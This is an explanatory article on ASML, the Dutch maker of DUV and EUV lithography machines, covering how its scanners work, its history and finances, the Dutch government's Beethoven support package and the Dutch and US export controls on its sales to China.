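# ASML: the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines and the dispute over its sales to China

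## What does ASML make, and how did it become the only supplier of EUV machines?

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chip manufacturers use to print circuit patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The electronics group Philips and the equipment maker ASM International founded it in 1984, and it is based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. Its customers include TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Intel of the United States. Most of the machines it sells use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and these print most of the layers in the world's chips. Manufacturers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, whose light has a much shorter wavelength, for the finest layers of the most advanced chips. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML in DUV, but ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 confirms that it has no competitor in EUV. For that reason, the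 American, Dutch and Chinese governments have disputed for years what it may sell and to whom.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a factory builds each one with the same steps. It deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. The lithography machine projects the pattern onto the resist. The factory then bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern, etches away the excess material with reactive gases, and may bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. ASML says it can take six months to turn a wafer into finished chips.

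The pattern for each layer of the chip sits on a plate called a mask, usually at four times its final size. The machine's optics shrink the image and focus it onto a rectangle of the wafer no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres. Engineers call the machine a scanner because light sweeps across the rectangle while the mask and wafer move in step. The wafer then shifts so the machine can print the next rectangle. On the newest machines, each layer must line up with the one beneath it to within about a nanometre, which is a millionth of a millimetre. An error of a few nanometres can make the chip useless.

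### The limit on how fine a line can be

One short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, governs how small a pattern a scanner can print:

**smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA**

"Feature" means the width of one line in a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, from resist chemistry to mask corrections, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. The table applies the formula with k1 = 0.3 and compares the results with the resolutions stated in ASML's *Light and lasers* and *EUV lithography systems*. The last column shows the k1 that each stated resolution implies.

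| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Result at k1 = 0.3 | Stated by ASML | Implied k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| Low NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

Immersion machines reach an NA of 1.35 by using a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, an NA above 1 was impossible without the water. But the table also shows that immersion has little room left to print finer lines. At the limit of k1 = 0.25, the formula gives 35.7 nanometres, and the press release *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) already announced 36.5. Immersion machines have become faster and more accurate since then, but in a single exposure they cannot print lines much finer than they did in 2007.

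The names of chip generations, such as "7 nm" or "2 nm", are labels and not measurements of anything on the chip. More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) puts the pitch of the finest wiring (one line plus one gap) at roughly 40 nanometres in the 7 nm generation and around 21 in the 2 nm generation. Immersion DUV can print lines and gaps as small as 38 nanometres each in one exposure, which makes a pitch of 76.

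### Several exposures in place of one

Chipmakers got below a pitch of 76 nanometres with multi-patterning. Up to the 28 nm generation, they could put a whole layer on one mask, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* recounts. From 20 nm on, they split the densest layers across two or more masks, each with lines far enough apart to print clearly, and printed one set of lines in the gaps left by another. Ideally, two exposures halve the pitch to 38 nanometres and four bring it to 19. Every extra mask requires another exposure and usually another round of coating and etching. It also adds a chance of misaligning the pattern, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

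A low NA EUV machine prints a pitch of about 26 nanometres in one exposure. The savings from this are less certain than ASML's marketing suggests. According to a piece on SemiWiki, a trade website, two DUV exposures are "much cheaper" than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and even four DUV exposures use just under 85% of the energy of one EUV exposure. Korczynski compared whole sequences of process steps in a cost model that excludes yield losses, and found that the DUV and EUV routes cost about the same. Yield and manufacturing time made EUV the better choice. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because DUV does well where two exposures are enough, but its advantage shrinks as masks are added and errors increase. Chipmakers that are free to buy either kind of machine print their most intricate layers with EUV and the rest with DUV.

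### Inside an EUV machine

ASML's machines make their 13.5-nanometre light from tin, because no lamp or industrial laser emits enough light at that wavelength to print chips. A generator shoots 50,000 molten tin droplets a second, each about 25 microns wide, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons (up to 13 each, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*). The plasma radiates in every direction over a broad range of wavelengths. A curved mirror, called the collector, gathers the useful part and reflects it towards the scanner.

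Some of the tin does not turn into light, and splashes of it would ruin the collector mirror. A stream of gas therefore flows over the mirror, converts stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away. Such contamination helped keep EUV out of mass production for years, but collectors now typically last well over a year before a factory has to replace them.

Nearly every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light. The light therefore travels in a near-vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in a DUV machine. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, which together reflect light that a plain surface would absorb, and is polished to a smoothness of less than an atom's thickness. ASML says that if such a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be one millimetre tall. The mask is also a mirror. One group of mirrors shapes the beam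 and directs it onto the mask, and a second group shrinks the reflected pattern and projects it onto the wafer, which sits on a fast-moving stage.

Some light is lost at every reflection. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) reports an estimate by ASML's engineers that the source must deliver more than 200 watts to expose 100 wafers an hour, though only about 0.55 watts, less than 0.3%, needs to reach the wafer. Source power therefore determines how many wafers a machine can print, and it was too low for most of EUV's development. Current sources deliver about 600 watts from lasers of up to 40 kilowatts, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. ASML's current standard model exposes 220 wafers an hour.

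ASML has help building the hardest parts of its EUV machines. The mirrors come from Zeiss, a German optics company that has supplied the lenses or mirrors for every ASML system since the late 1980s. Trumpf, a German maker of machine tools and lasers, supplies the carbon dioxide laser, whose pulses are strengthened by five successive amplifiers. The tin source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns. American technology of this kind later gave the US government grounds to claim a say over ASML's exports. ASML's 5,100 suppliers make most of the parts and modules, while ASML designs the machine, assembles it, writes its control software and maintains it in the customer's factory.

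### A Philips project that nobody wanted

Philips began developing wafer steppers, the forerunners of today's scanners, in its research laboratory in the early 1970s. By 1983 it had a machine, the PAS 2000, and a group of about 50 engineers, but it no longer wanted to fund them. In *ASML's founding story*, van Duijn (2024) puts the cost of improving, building and marketing the machine at about 120 million guilders, or some €245 million in today's money. Philips would have preferred to join forces with Perkin-Elmer, the American market leader. But as the junior partner, Philips hesitated to give Perkin-Elmer access to its research laboratories. The talks dragged on, and Perkin-Elmer chose a start-up from Liechtenstein instead. That left ASM International, a much smaller Dutch firm whose founder, Arthur del Prado, had wanted the deal all along. The joint venture opened on 1 April 1984. Forty-seven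 of the Philips engineers joined, somewhat reluctantly, because they were giving up jobs for life.

They had reason to hesitate, because the PAS 2000 moved its wafers with oil hydraulics, which were awkward in a cleanroom, and a company history, ASML (2004), describes the machine as "already largely technically obsolete" when it appeared. GCA of the United States and Nikon led the market. In 1986 the PAS 2500 fixed the technical fault and ASML began its partnership with Zeiss, but it still had few customers. By 1988 ASM International could no longer keep investing and pulled out, just as Philips was cutting costs everywhere. According to ASML's *History*, the company survived because its managers won over Henk Bodt, a Philips board member, who persuaded his colleagues to fund it once more.

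That money led to the PAS 5500, launched in the early 1990s, which won ASML the large customers it had lacked and made it profitable. In 1995 the company listed its shares in Amsterdam and New York. Philips sold half its stake at the listing and the rest over the following years, before the EUV machines came to market.

### Water first, then EUV

ASML made its two most important bets at about the same time, and one was on EUV, then a laboratory technique. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers set up a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for research at three US national laboratories. American lithography firms had by then lost most of their market to Nikon and Canon, and the US government did not want the Japanese companies to get the results. Both stayed outside the consortium. ASML was allowed to join in 1999 in return for promising to do research and buy components in the United States.

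Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the last sizeable American lithography maker, in a share deal worth about $1.6 billion when ASML announced it in October 2000. Silicon Valley Group was a supplier to Intel and a second participant in the consortium's work. It had also taken over the lithography business of Perkin-Elmer, the company that had turned Philips down in 1983.

The other bet was immersion, which meant putting water under the existing lens. Around 2000 the industry expected to move from a laser wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157, but that required lenses of a crystal that proved very hard to make. Immersion gave a greater gain with less difficulty. ASML showed its first immersion machine in 2003, had a volume production model in 2006 and reached an NA of 1.35 in 2007, by which time its customers had processed more than two million wafers on immersion systems. ASML had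 already drawn level with Nikon in sales early in the decade, and immersion put it far ahead. Nikon followed late and won few customers besides Intel, and Canon never became a serious seller of immersion machines.

The profits from immersion paid for EUV, which took far longer to develop than anyone had planned. ASML puts its spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years. It shipped a prototype to an Asian chipmaker's research site in 2010, but the light source was too weak for production, and chipmakers who needed the machine began to worry that it would never come. In 2012 Intel bought 15% of ASML's shares, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for about €3.85 billion in total. The three also promised €1.38 billion for research over five years, some of it for machines to handle larger wafers, a plan the industry later dropped. ASML passed the money from the share sale on to its other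 shareholders, so only the research money funded development. The deal also tied the three largest buyers of advanced machines to a single supplier.

In October 2012 ASML agreed to buy Cymer for €1.95 billion, and completed the purchase in 2013. Cymer had been an independent supplier of light sources to ASML and its rivals, and its EUV source was the main cause of delay in ASML's EUV program. Owning Cymer let ASML put its own people and money into fixing the source. The turning point came in 2016, when customers started to order production machines in batches. In early 2020 ASML celebrated shipping its hundredth EUV system.

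### Why the others gave up, and what a newcomer would face

Nikon and Canon both worked on EUV in the 2000s, and Nikon built prototype scanners, but neither company brought a machine to market. The most likely reason is that finishing one would have cost billions, with no certain completion date, at a time when their DUV sales were shrinking and the 2008 financial crisis was reducing orders. They also lacked the American consortium's early results. After 2012 the best customers had a stake in ASML's success, so Nikon and Canon had little reason to start again. ASML needed more than good engineers to succeed. The company nearly failed in 1988, owed its place in the consortium to American distrust of Japan, and needed its customers' money to finish its EUV machine.

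A newcomer today would have to reproduce a tin source that runs day and night, mirrors that Zeiss took decades to learn to make, and stages and software that hold everything in place to a nanometre. It would then have to persuade a chipmaker to risk a factory on an untried machine, when ASML has years of experience with its systems in production. ASML is also still improving its machines, and spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. In tests in San Diego that year, it ran a source at 1,000 watts, with twice as many droplets and three laser pulses for each. It aims to have machines that expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030.

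### High NA in 2026

The newest EUV machines raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55. ASML says this lets one exposure print features 1.7 times smaller, so 2.9 times as many transistors fit in the same area. A High NA machine costs about $380 million according to More Than Moore, or $400 million according to LaPedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. A low NA machine costs roughly $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

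The wider cone of light also reduces the area that one exposure can cover. To work with existing masks, the optics shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other, which halves the area to 26 by 16.5 millimetres. A chip larger than that needs two exposures, joined at a seam. More Than Moore reports work by IBM and the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts the cost of one High NA exposure at about two and a half times that of a low NA one. On those numbers, two low NA exposures are still cheaper than one High NA exposure, and the new machine saves money only when it replaces three or more, which SemiAnalysis expects for most layers around 2030. The same reasoning applied earlier to the choice between DUV and EUV.

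Intel has not waited, and on 15 July 2026 it became the first company to ship logic chips from volume production with High NA, as the two firms announced in ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The chips are some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, and High NA prints only certain layers of them, with yields that match those of low NA machines. This is good evidence that the machine works in a factory, but weak evidence that it is worth the money, because Intel designed the process, 18A, around low NA and can print the same layers either way. In effect, Intel is practising for its next process, 14A, which it plans to produce in volume in 2028. Intel made the opposite choice in the 2010s, when it stayed with DUV while TSMC took up EUV, and it lost its lead. In September, Intel and ASML (2026) reported that more than a million wafers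 had been processed with High NA, but the total includes machine tests and research, and they did not say how many became products.

Other chipmakers are following. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten High NA systems at work at four customers in September, with three more being shipped or installed. Samsung plans to use the technology for memory chips by 2028, and TrendForce relays a Korean report that SK hynix also has 2028 in mind. As late as July, LaPedus wrote that TSMC found High NA too expensive and had no near-term plans for it. But on 8 September TSMC and ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would begin volume production with High NA in 2030, which is about when SemiAnalysis expected the technology to make economic sense. The two companies also began working to double the length of the mask to 12 inches, which would remove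 the seam, with a pilot line planned by 2031 and production by 2033. van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, called the announcement a major shift after years in which TSMC had played the technology down.

### Challengers outside China

No company outside China is close to selling a rival EUV scanner. Since 2023, Canon has offered a machine that presses the pattern into the resist like a stamp and needs no EUV light. It is cheaper, but the stamp touches the wafer, so defects and alignment are harder to control, and makers of leading-edge processors have not adopted it for volume production. Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it was developing a scanner that uses X-rays.

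The most direct challenge is to the tin source. TRUMPF says that making EUV light without its kind of laser would take a particle accelerator the size of a football pitch. The Californian start-up xLight proposes to build roughly that kind of accelerator, which would supply several scanners at once with more light than tin can produce. Feedbagel's short market summary, *ASML's EUV Lithography Monopoly Drives Strong Financial Results and Growth*, placed xLight at the laboratory stage in 2026. xLight intends to sell light, not scanners, so even if it succeeds, the scanners would still come from ASML.

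## How is ASML run as a business, and why did the Dutch government pay to keep it?

Peter Wennink and Martin van den Brink led ASML while EUV went from a delayed and uncertain project to the company's largest source of machine sales. Wennink, an accountant, joined as finance chief in 1999 and became chief executive in 2013. Van den Brink, an engineer who had been there since 1984, ran technology and largely decided what ASML would build next. They shared the title of president, and both retired in April 2024.

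Christophe Fouquet, who had run the EUV business, took over from Wennink and is responsible for overall strategy and results. Van den Brink's post stayed empty until October 2025, when ASML named Marco Pieters as technology chief. Roger Dassen, finance chief since 2018, oversees forecasts, dividends and share buybacks. His department also tracks output per employee across the company.

Fouquet and Dassen sat on the Board of Management in 2025 with three other executives, who were in charge of operations, purchasing and customers. A separate Supervisory Board appoints and oversees the executives, as is usual in large Dutch companies. ASML's *Corporate governance* lists nine supervisors, only two of them Dutch, and puts Fouquet's pay for 2025 at about €7 million.

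### The Mistral stake and the job cuts

In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, for a stake of about 11%, which was unusual for a machine builder. Dassen explains the decision in *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report. He says that ASML's machines depend heavily on software, that Mistral's models can help write it, and that Mistral's staff understand how ASML's engineers work. He also wants AI to correct for temperature changes as small as a thousandth of a degree, to schedule production and to diagnose faults in customers' factories.

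These are good reasons to be Mistral's customer but weaker reasons to own part of it, since most companies that use AI to write code just pay for access. ASML may also have wanted to keep a large AI developer in Europe. ASML could easily afford the stake, which cost about an eighth of the cash it had left that year after investing in its own business.

On 28 January 2026, the day it reported record annual sales, ASML announced that it would cut about 1,700 jobs, or 4% of its staff. Some 1,400 of them were in the Netherlands and the rest in the United States. Most were management posts in the Technology and IT departments. ASML (2026) told staff that engineers were losing time to slow procedures and wanted to get back to engineering. Many of them worked in a matrix, answering to both project leaders and department heads. Under the new structure, most would work on one product and one module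 of it. Bloomberg's *ASML Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs to Reduce Management Layers* (2026) adds that customers had complained about the company's complexity.

The unions objected to forced redundancies at a company with record profits, and more than a thousand employees protested in Veldhoven in March. In June ASML agreed with the unions to force nobody out before 1 May 2027 (Omroep Brabant, *Akkoord ASML*, 2026). In October *ASML wijkt af van sociaal plan* (Monterie, 2026) reported that redundant IT managers would get less than eight weeks on full pay to look for work, although the agreement had promised more than five months. The unions walked out of talks in November because ASML had delayed the new structure and so shortened the search period (Nieuws.nl, *ASML*, 2026).

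On 3 December ASML announced 441 redundancies, far fewer than it had first planned. Dutch news reports disagree about what the number covers. Omroep Brabant's *441 ontslagen bij ASML in plaats van de eerder aangekondigde 1400* (2026) takes it as the total for the Netherlands. Nieuws.nl's *ASML ontslaat veel minder werknemers dan gemeld* (2026) applies it only to the Technology department, where ASML had originally planned 1,300 cuts. The second reading is more specific, and if it is right, the IT redundancies are in addition to the 441. Both reports say the number of redundancies fell by about two thirds. ASML had said from the start that it would create new engineering jobs and that some of the affected managers could move into them.

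### Fewer machines, higher prices

ASML earns money by selling machines and by servicing and upgrading the ones its customers already have. It calls the second business "installed base management."

| Period | Total net sales | Of which service and upgrades | Gross margin | Net income | Lithography machines sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €27.6bn | €5.6bn | 51.3% | €7.8bn | 449 |
| 2024 | €28.3bn | €6.5bn | 51.3% | €7.6bn | 418 |
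| 2025 | €32.7bn | €8.2bn | 52.8% | €9.6bn | 327 |
| January–September 2026 | €29.8bn | €8.5bn | 55% | €10.6bn | 291 |

In 2025 ASML sold 22% fewer machines than in 2024, but its revenue rose 16% because it sold more of the expensive types and fewer of the cheap ones. Only 48 of the 327 machines were EUV systems (44 low NA and four High NA). According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, these brought in €11.6 billion, or 48% of revenue from machines.

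Those figures can also be used to check price estimates, since ASML does not publish its prices. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts a High NA machine at about €350 million and a low NA machine at €170 million to €200 million. If the four High NA machines cost €1.4 billion together, the 44 low NA machines averaged about €230 million, well above that range. The range is probably out of date. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML attributes the 39% growth in EUV sales in 2025 to selling more machines and to a significantly higher price, since most buyers took the newest low NA model.

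The 279 DUV machines sold that year, of which 131 were immersion systems, cost far less. Together with ASML's measuring and inspection equipment, they brought in about €12.9 billion, so the average DUV machine cost at most about €46 million. Immersion systems cost more than the older types.

Revenue from service and upgrades grew 26% in 2025, faster than machine sales. Upgrading a scanner lets a chipmaker process more wafers an hour without waiting for a new machine. ASML upgraded many of its newest low NA machines at customers' sites that year and booked the money as service revenue, though it might otherwise have counted as machine sales.

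### The record quarter and the 2030 range

In the third quarter of 2026, ASML had sales of €11.7 billion and a gross margin of 57.5%. Its net income was €5.0 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company sold 113 new machines, up from 86 in the second quarter, and that strong demand for upgrades pushed service revenue above its forecast.

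The quarter's profit is harder to explain than its sales, because it was about €0.7 billion higher than ASML's forecasts for costs and tax would imply. A gross margin of 57.5% left about €6.7 billion. ASML had expected to spend roughly €1.6 billion of that on research, sales and administration, and to pay tax at around 17%, which would leave a profit of about €4.2 billion. The extra profit probably came from a one-off gain or a lower tax bill, so multiplying the quarter's profit by four would be a poor way to estimate the year's.

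ASML raised its 2026 sales forecast three times. In January, ASML (2026) expected total net sales of €34–39 billion. It raised the range to €36–40 billion in April, €43–45 billion in July and €44–45 billion in October. The October forecast would mean growth of 35% to 38% in one year. It depends on fourth-quarter sales of at least €14.2 billion, which would be by far the company's largest quarter ever.

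In November 2024 ASML told investors to expect annual sales of €44 billion, €52 billion or €60 billion in 2030, depending on how the chip market developed. It now expects to reach the lowest figure in 2026, four years early, with a gross margin of about 56%, the bottom of its range for 2030. The old range looks too cautious, and ASML plans to update it on 10 June 2027. But the 2030 figures described sales that ASML thought it could sustain, whereas sales in 2026 reflect a rush to build factories for AI chips, and chipmakers have cut their spending sharply after earlier rushes.

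### A handful of buyers

Very few companies can afford EUV machines. TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced processors for other firms, and Samsung and Intel are the other large processor makers that buy the machines. Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron hold most of the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers. Chinese chipmakers, which are not allowed to buy EUV machines, bought about a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025.

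ASML has so few buyers that one company's building plans can change its figures within months. According to heise online, South Korea, home to Samsung and SK hynix, accounted for 25% of machine sales in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, when memory makers accounted for half. A single quarter exaggerates such swings because a few EUV machines are worth a billion euros. Still, the shift towards memory was large, since memory makers had bought €8.4 billion of machines in 2025, compared with €16.1 billion for makers of processors and other logic chips.

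ASML and its customers depend on each other. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) cites estimates that ASML has 94% of the world market for lithography machines. Chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines from anyone else, and ASML cannot replace TSMC or Samsung as customers.

### More orders than machines

Production capacity limited ASML's sales in 2026. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low NA EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines. It planned to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Capacity would then be roughly 85 EUV and 170 immersion machines in 2027, and 110 and 220 in 2028.

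By October, Fouquet was saying that planned supply would fall short of demand in both years and that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. A JPMorgan analyst thought ASML had probably sold all its EUV machines for 2027.

ASML's capacity to expand depends on its suppliers as well as its own workforce in Veldhoven. Before ASML can ship more scanners, Zeiss has to polish more mirrors, Trumpf has to build more lasers, and thousands of smaller suppliers have to buy equipment of their own. All of them must commit money years before the machines are paid for. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that customers interested in a future order have not yet bought anything and can still change their forecasts.

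They have done so before. In 2022, during an earlier chip shortage, ASML planned to have the capacity to build 90 low NA machines a year by 2025 or 2026. Demand then weakened, and it sold 42 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. The order book is a better sign this time, because ASML started 2026 with €38.8 billion of orders, more than its total sales in 2025. But outsiders can no longer track the order book each quarter, because the company stopped publishing new orders in 2026.

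### Why ASML threatened to grow elsewhere

To keep growing, ASML needed workers, homes and electricity, and it had begun to doubt that it would find them around Eindhoven. About 40% of its 23,000 employees in the Netherlands came from abroad. In late 2023 the Dutch parliament cut back a tax break that let employers pay skilled foreign workers up to 30% of their salary tax-free for five years. It also voted to end an exemption from dividend tax for companies that buy back their own shares. In November Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party won the general election, and several parties wanted fewer foreign students and fewer university courses in English.

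In January 2024 Wennink publicly warned that ASML would grow somewhere else if it could not get the people it needed in the Netherlands. The region was also short of housing, its roads were congested, and the national grid operator, TenneT, had stopped accepting new large connections in the province in 2022.

On 6 March 2024 the newspaper *De Telegraaf* reported that the government had set up a confidential task force, code-named Beethoven, to keep ASML from moving activities abroad. The newspaper mentioned France as one possible destination. The government took the threat seriously, partly because Shell and Unilever had recently given up their Dutch head offices for London.

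ASML was never likely to leave the Netherlands altogether. Its engineers, assembly halls and many of its suppliers are in and around Veldhoven, and moving them during a boom would have set it back years. But it could have built its next big site in another country, and later moved its head office abroad too.

### What the €2.5 billion bought

The government responded on 28 March 2024 with a €2.51 billion package running to 2030, which includes no cash grant to ASML. The state pays about €1.7 billion, and the province, the municipalities and local companies pay the rest. About €450 million goes to training technicians and engineers for the chip industry, followed by €80 million a year after 2030. Most of the remainder is for housing and transport around Eindhoven. The government also promised to work on the shortage of grid capacity.

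ASML's commitments in return were much looser, and none would stop a future board from building abroad. The government wrote that it "assumes" the company will keep investing and will keep its legal, tax and actual headquarters in the Netherlands. In April ASML and the city of Eindhoven signed a letter of intent for a second campus in the north of the city. The company also promised Eindhoven University of Technology €80 million over ten years, largely for doctoral research.

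ASML got its quickest results from tax law, outside the Beethoven package. In the autumn of 2024 the next government reversed most of the cut to the tax break for foreign staff and kept share buybacks exempt from dividend tax. The tax break will be a flat 27% from 2027. In January 2026 ASML announced a new buyback of up to €12 billion. The normal 15% dividend tax on the full amount would be about €1.8 billion, roughly what the state is paying for Beethoven.

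Progress has been uneven. The training money went to four regions, Eindhoven, Delft, Twente and Groningen, so much of it benefits ASML only indirectly. The government that distributed it also cut the general higher education budget by several hundred million euros a year. Homes, roads and power lines take longer to build, and TenneT will be reinforcing the Brabant grid until near the end of the decade.

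The campus has advanced furthest. It has planning approval and will have room for 20,000 employees, the first of whom should move in early in 2028, according to *与荷兰工会谈判后，阿斯麦缩减裁员规模* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. ASML confirmed in January 2026, when it announced the job cuts, that it still intended to build there. Beethoven came with no promise about the number of jobs, so the cuts did not break one, but they were awkward less than two years after taxpayers had funded the package.

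### Was it a subsidy?

Critics of the Beethoven package argue that ASML could have paid for the region's roads itself. The company earned €7.8 billion in 2023, three times the value of the package, and its new share buyback programme is nearly five times as large as the package. Critics also argue that paying a company after it threatens to leave may encourage others to make the same threat.

Their second complaint is that the package could worsen Eindhoven's housing shortage for residents who do not earn an engineer's salary. ASML's hiring is one reason homes there are already scarce and expensive, and the package makes room for another 20,000 employees. Schools, hospitals and small suppliers also need homes for their staff, and the suppliers compete with ASML for technicians.

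The government replied that it was paying for public goods. Anyone can live in the houses, ride the buses or take the courses, and the region would have needed them without ASML. It also argued that the company supports many Dutch suppliers, who would lose work if it grew elsewhere. The tax figures partly support the government's case. ASML's income tax for 2025 was €2.0 billion worldwide, so even part of one year's bill would cover much of what the state is spending over seven years.

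This reply answers the objection about the subsidy better than the one about the strain on current residents. Homes and rail links would keep their value even if ASML did worse than expected, while a cash grant would not. But the new homes will help current residents only if they are finished before the new employees arrive. The campus is due to open in 2028, and the money for housing and transport runs to 2030.

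The package may also have given the Dutch government some political influence. Scanners on the control list need a Dutch licence to be exported from the Netherlands, so the government would lose some of its control over these exports if production moved abroad.

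## What may ASML sell to China, and how much has it sold there?

ASML says it has never delivered an EUV machine to China. It needs a Dutch licence to send China any immersion machine in its current range, but not to send the simpler "dry" DUV machines, which print without water. The United States pressed for many of these limits and claims its own authority over ASML's machines. Even so, ASML's sales to Chinese customers came to €9.5 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2022 figure.

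### Why one machine can need two permissions

The European Union keeps a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence to leave the EU. A member state can add goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch trade minister adds goods by ministerial order and is responsible for the licences, while exporters apply to Dutch Customs (Baker McKenzie, *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment*, 2023). An application must name the destination, the recipient and the end user.

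The Dutch government calls its order "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and a machine needs a licence whether it is going to Taiwan or Shanghai. But officials judge each application separately, so they can approve the sale to Taiwan and refuse the one to Shanghai.

The American claim depends on what is in a machine and how it was made. Under the de minimis rule, the US controls a foreign product if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For goods going to China the share is normally 25%, but the US can set it at zero, so that one American part is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can control a product that has no American parts if its maker used certain American technology or equipment to produce it.

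An ASML scanner can need a Dutch licence because it is exported from the Netherlands and an American one because of its contents. ASML has factories in Wilton, Connecticut, and in San Diego, where Cymer makes light sources, including those for DUV machines. The US also regulates its own citizens and residents, who, according to ASML, face limits on supporting advanced Chinese factories even when the equipment is not American.

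### The restrictions since 2018

The first restriction needed no new law, because EUV machines were already on the EU list. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered one in 2018. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped the sale at the last minute by letting ASML's licence lapse. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the government acted under heavy American pressure.

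In October 2022 the US, acting alone, restricted exports to Chinese factories that made advanced memory or processors of roughly the 14 nm generation and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, required licences for American equipment going to those factories and barred Americans from supporting them without a licence. The rules did not list any ASML model, and ASML could still ship most of its Dutch-made scanners, but it had to keep its American staff away from those factories.

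American toolmakers were now losing sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding to align their export controls. They published no text, so outsiders can only infer its terms from the national rules that followed.

The Dutch rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, appeared in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence for any DUV scanner that can both print features of 45 nanometres or less and line up a new layer with one it printed earlier to within 1.50 nanometres.

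The first condition separates immersion machines from dry ones. The order calculates resolution using the Rayleigh formula with k1 set at 0.25, so a machine with 193-nanometre light needs a numerical aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nanometres. A dry machine's numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. The alignment condition then limits the order to the newer immersion machines, ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors. The order also covers their software and specially designed parts, so repairing a machine can require a licence too.

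ASML could still deliver some of these machines to China in 2023 under existing licences, but it warned customers there not to expect any from 2024, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the Dutch government had already partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. The order allows the minister to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, but ASML did not say why this one was partly revoked.

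The US had meanwhile gone further than the Dutch. On 17 October 2023 it extended its controls to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories. It set the de minimis share for these machines at zero, meaning that any US content was enough to bring them under US rules. The zero share applied only if the exporting country did not control the machines itself, so the Dutch government could take over the licensing by introducing its own controls.

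On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for immersion machines that align layers to between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, under an amendment published in the Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). ASML then had to apply to The Hague rather than Washington to export two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, as it announced in *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* suggested that the Dutch might be more lenient, but ASML expected no effect on its sales.

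The change let the Dutch government decide on each sale, but only while it kept the machines on its list. As written, the Dutch rule is also broader than the American one, because it requires a licence whether or not the buyer makes advanced chips. The government expected only nine applications at first and five a year after that, so one licence probably covers many machines.

In December 2024 the US applied the foreign direct product rule and a zero de minimis share to a wide range of chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. ASML's sales to China now depend partly on that exemption. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would let the US override it.

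In 2025, the Netherlands extended its export controls on equipment used around the scanner. From 1 April, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) required licences for tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, some tools that measure how well layers line up, and software that optimises patterns for DUV masks. It also required licences for equipment that makes a controlled immersion machine at least 1% faster, which limits ASML's ability to sell upgrades to Chinese customers who already own one.

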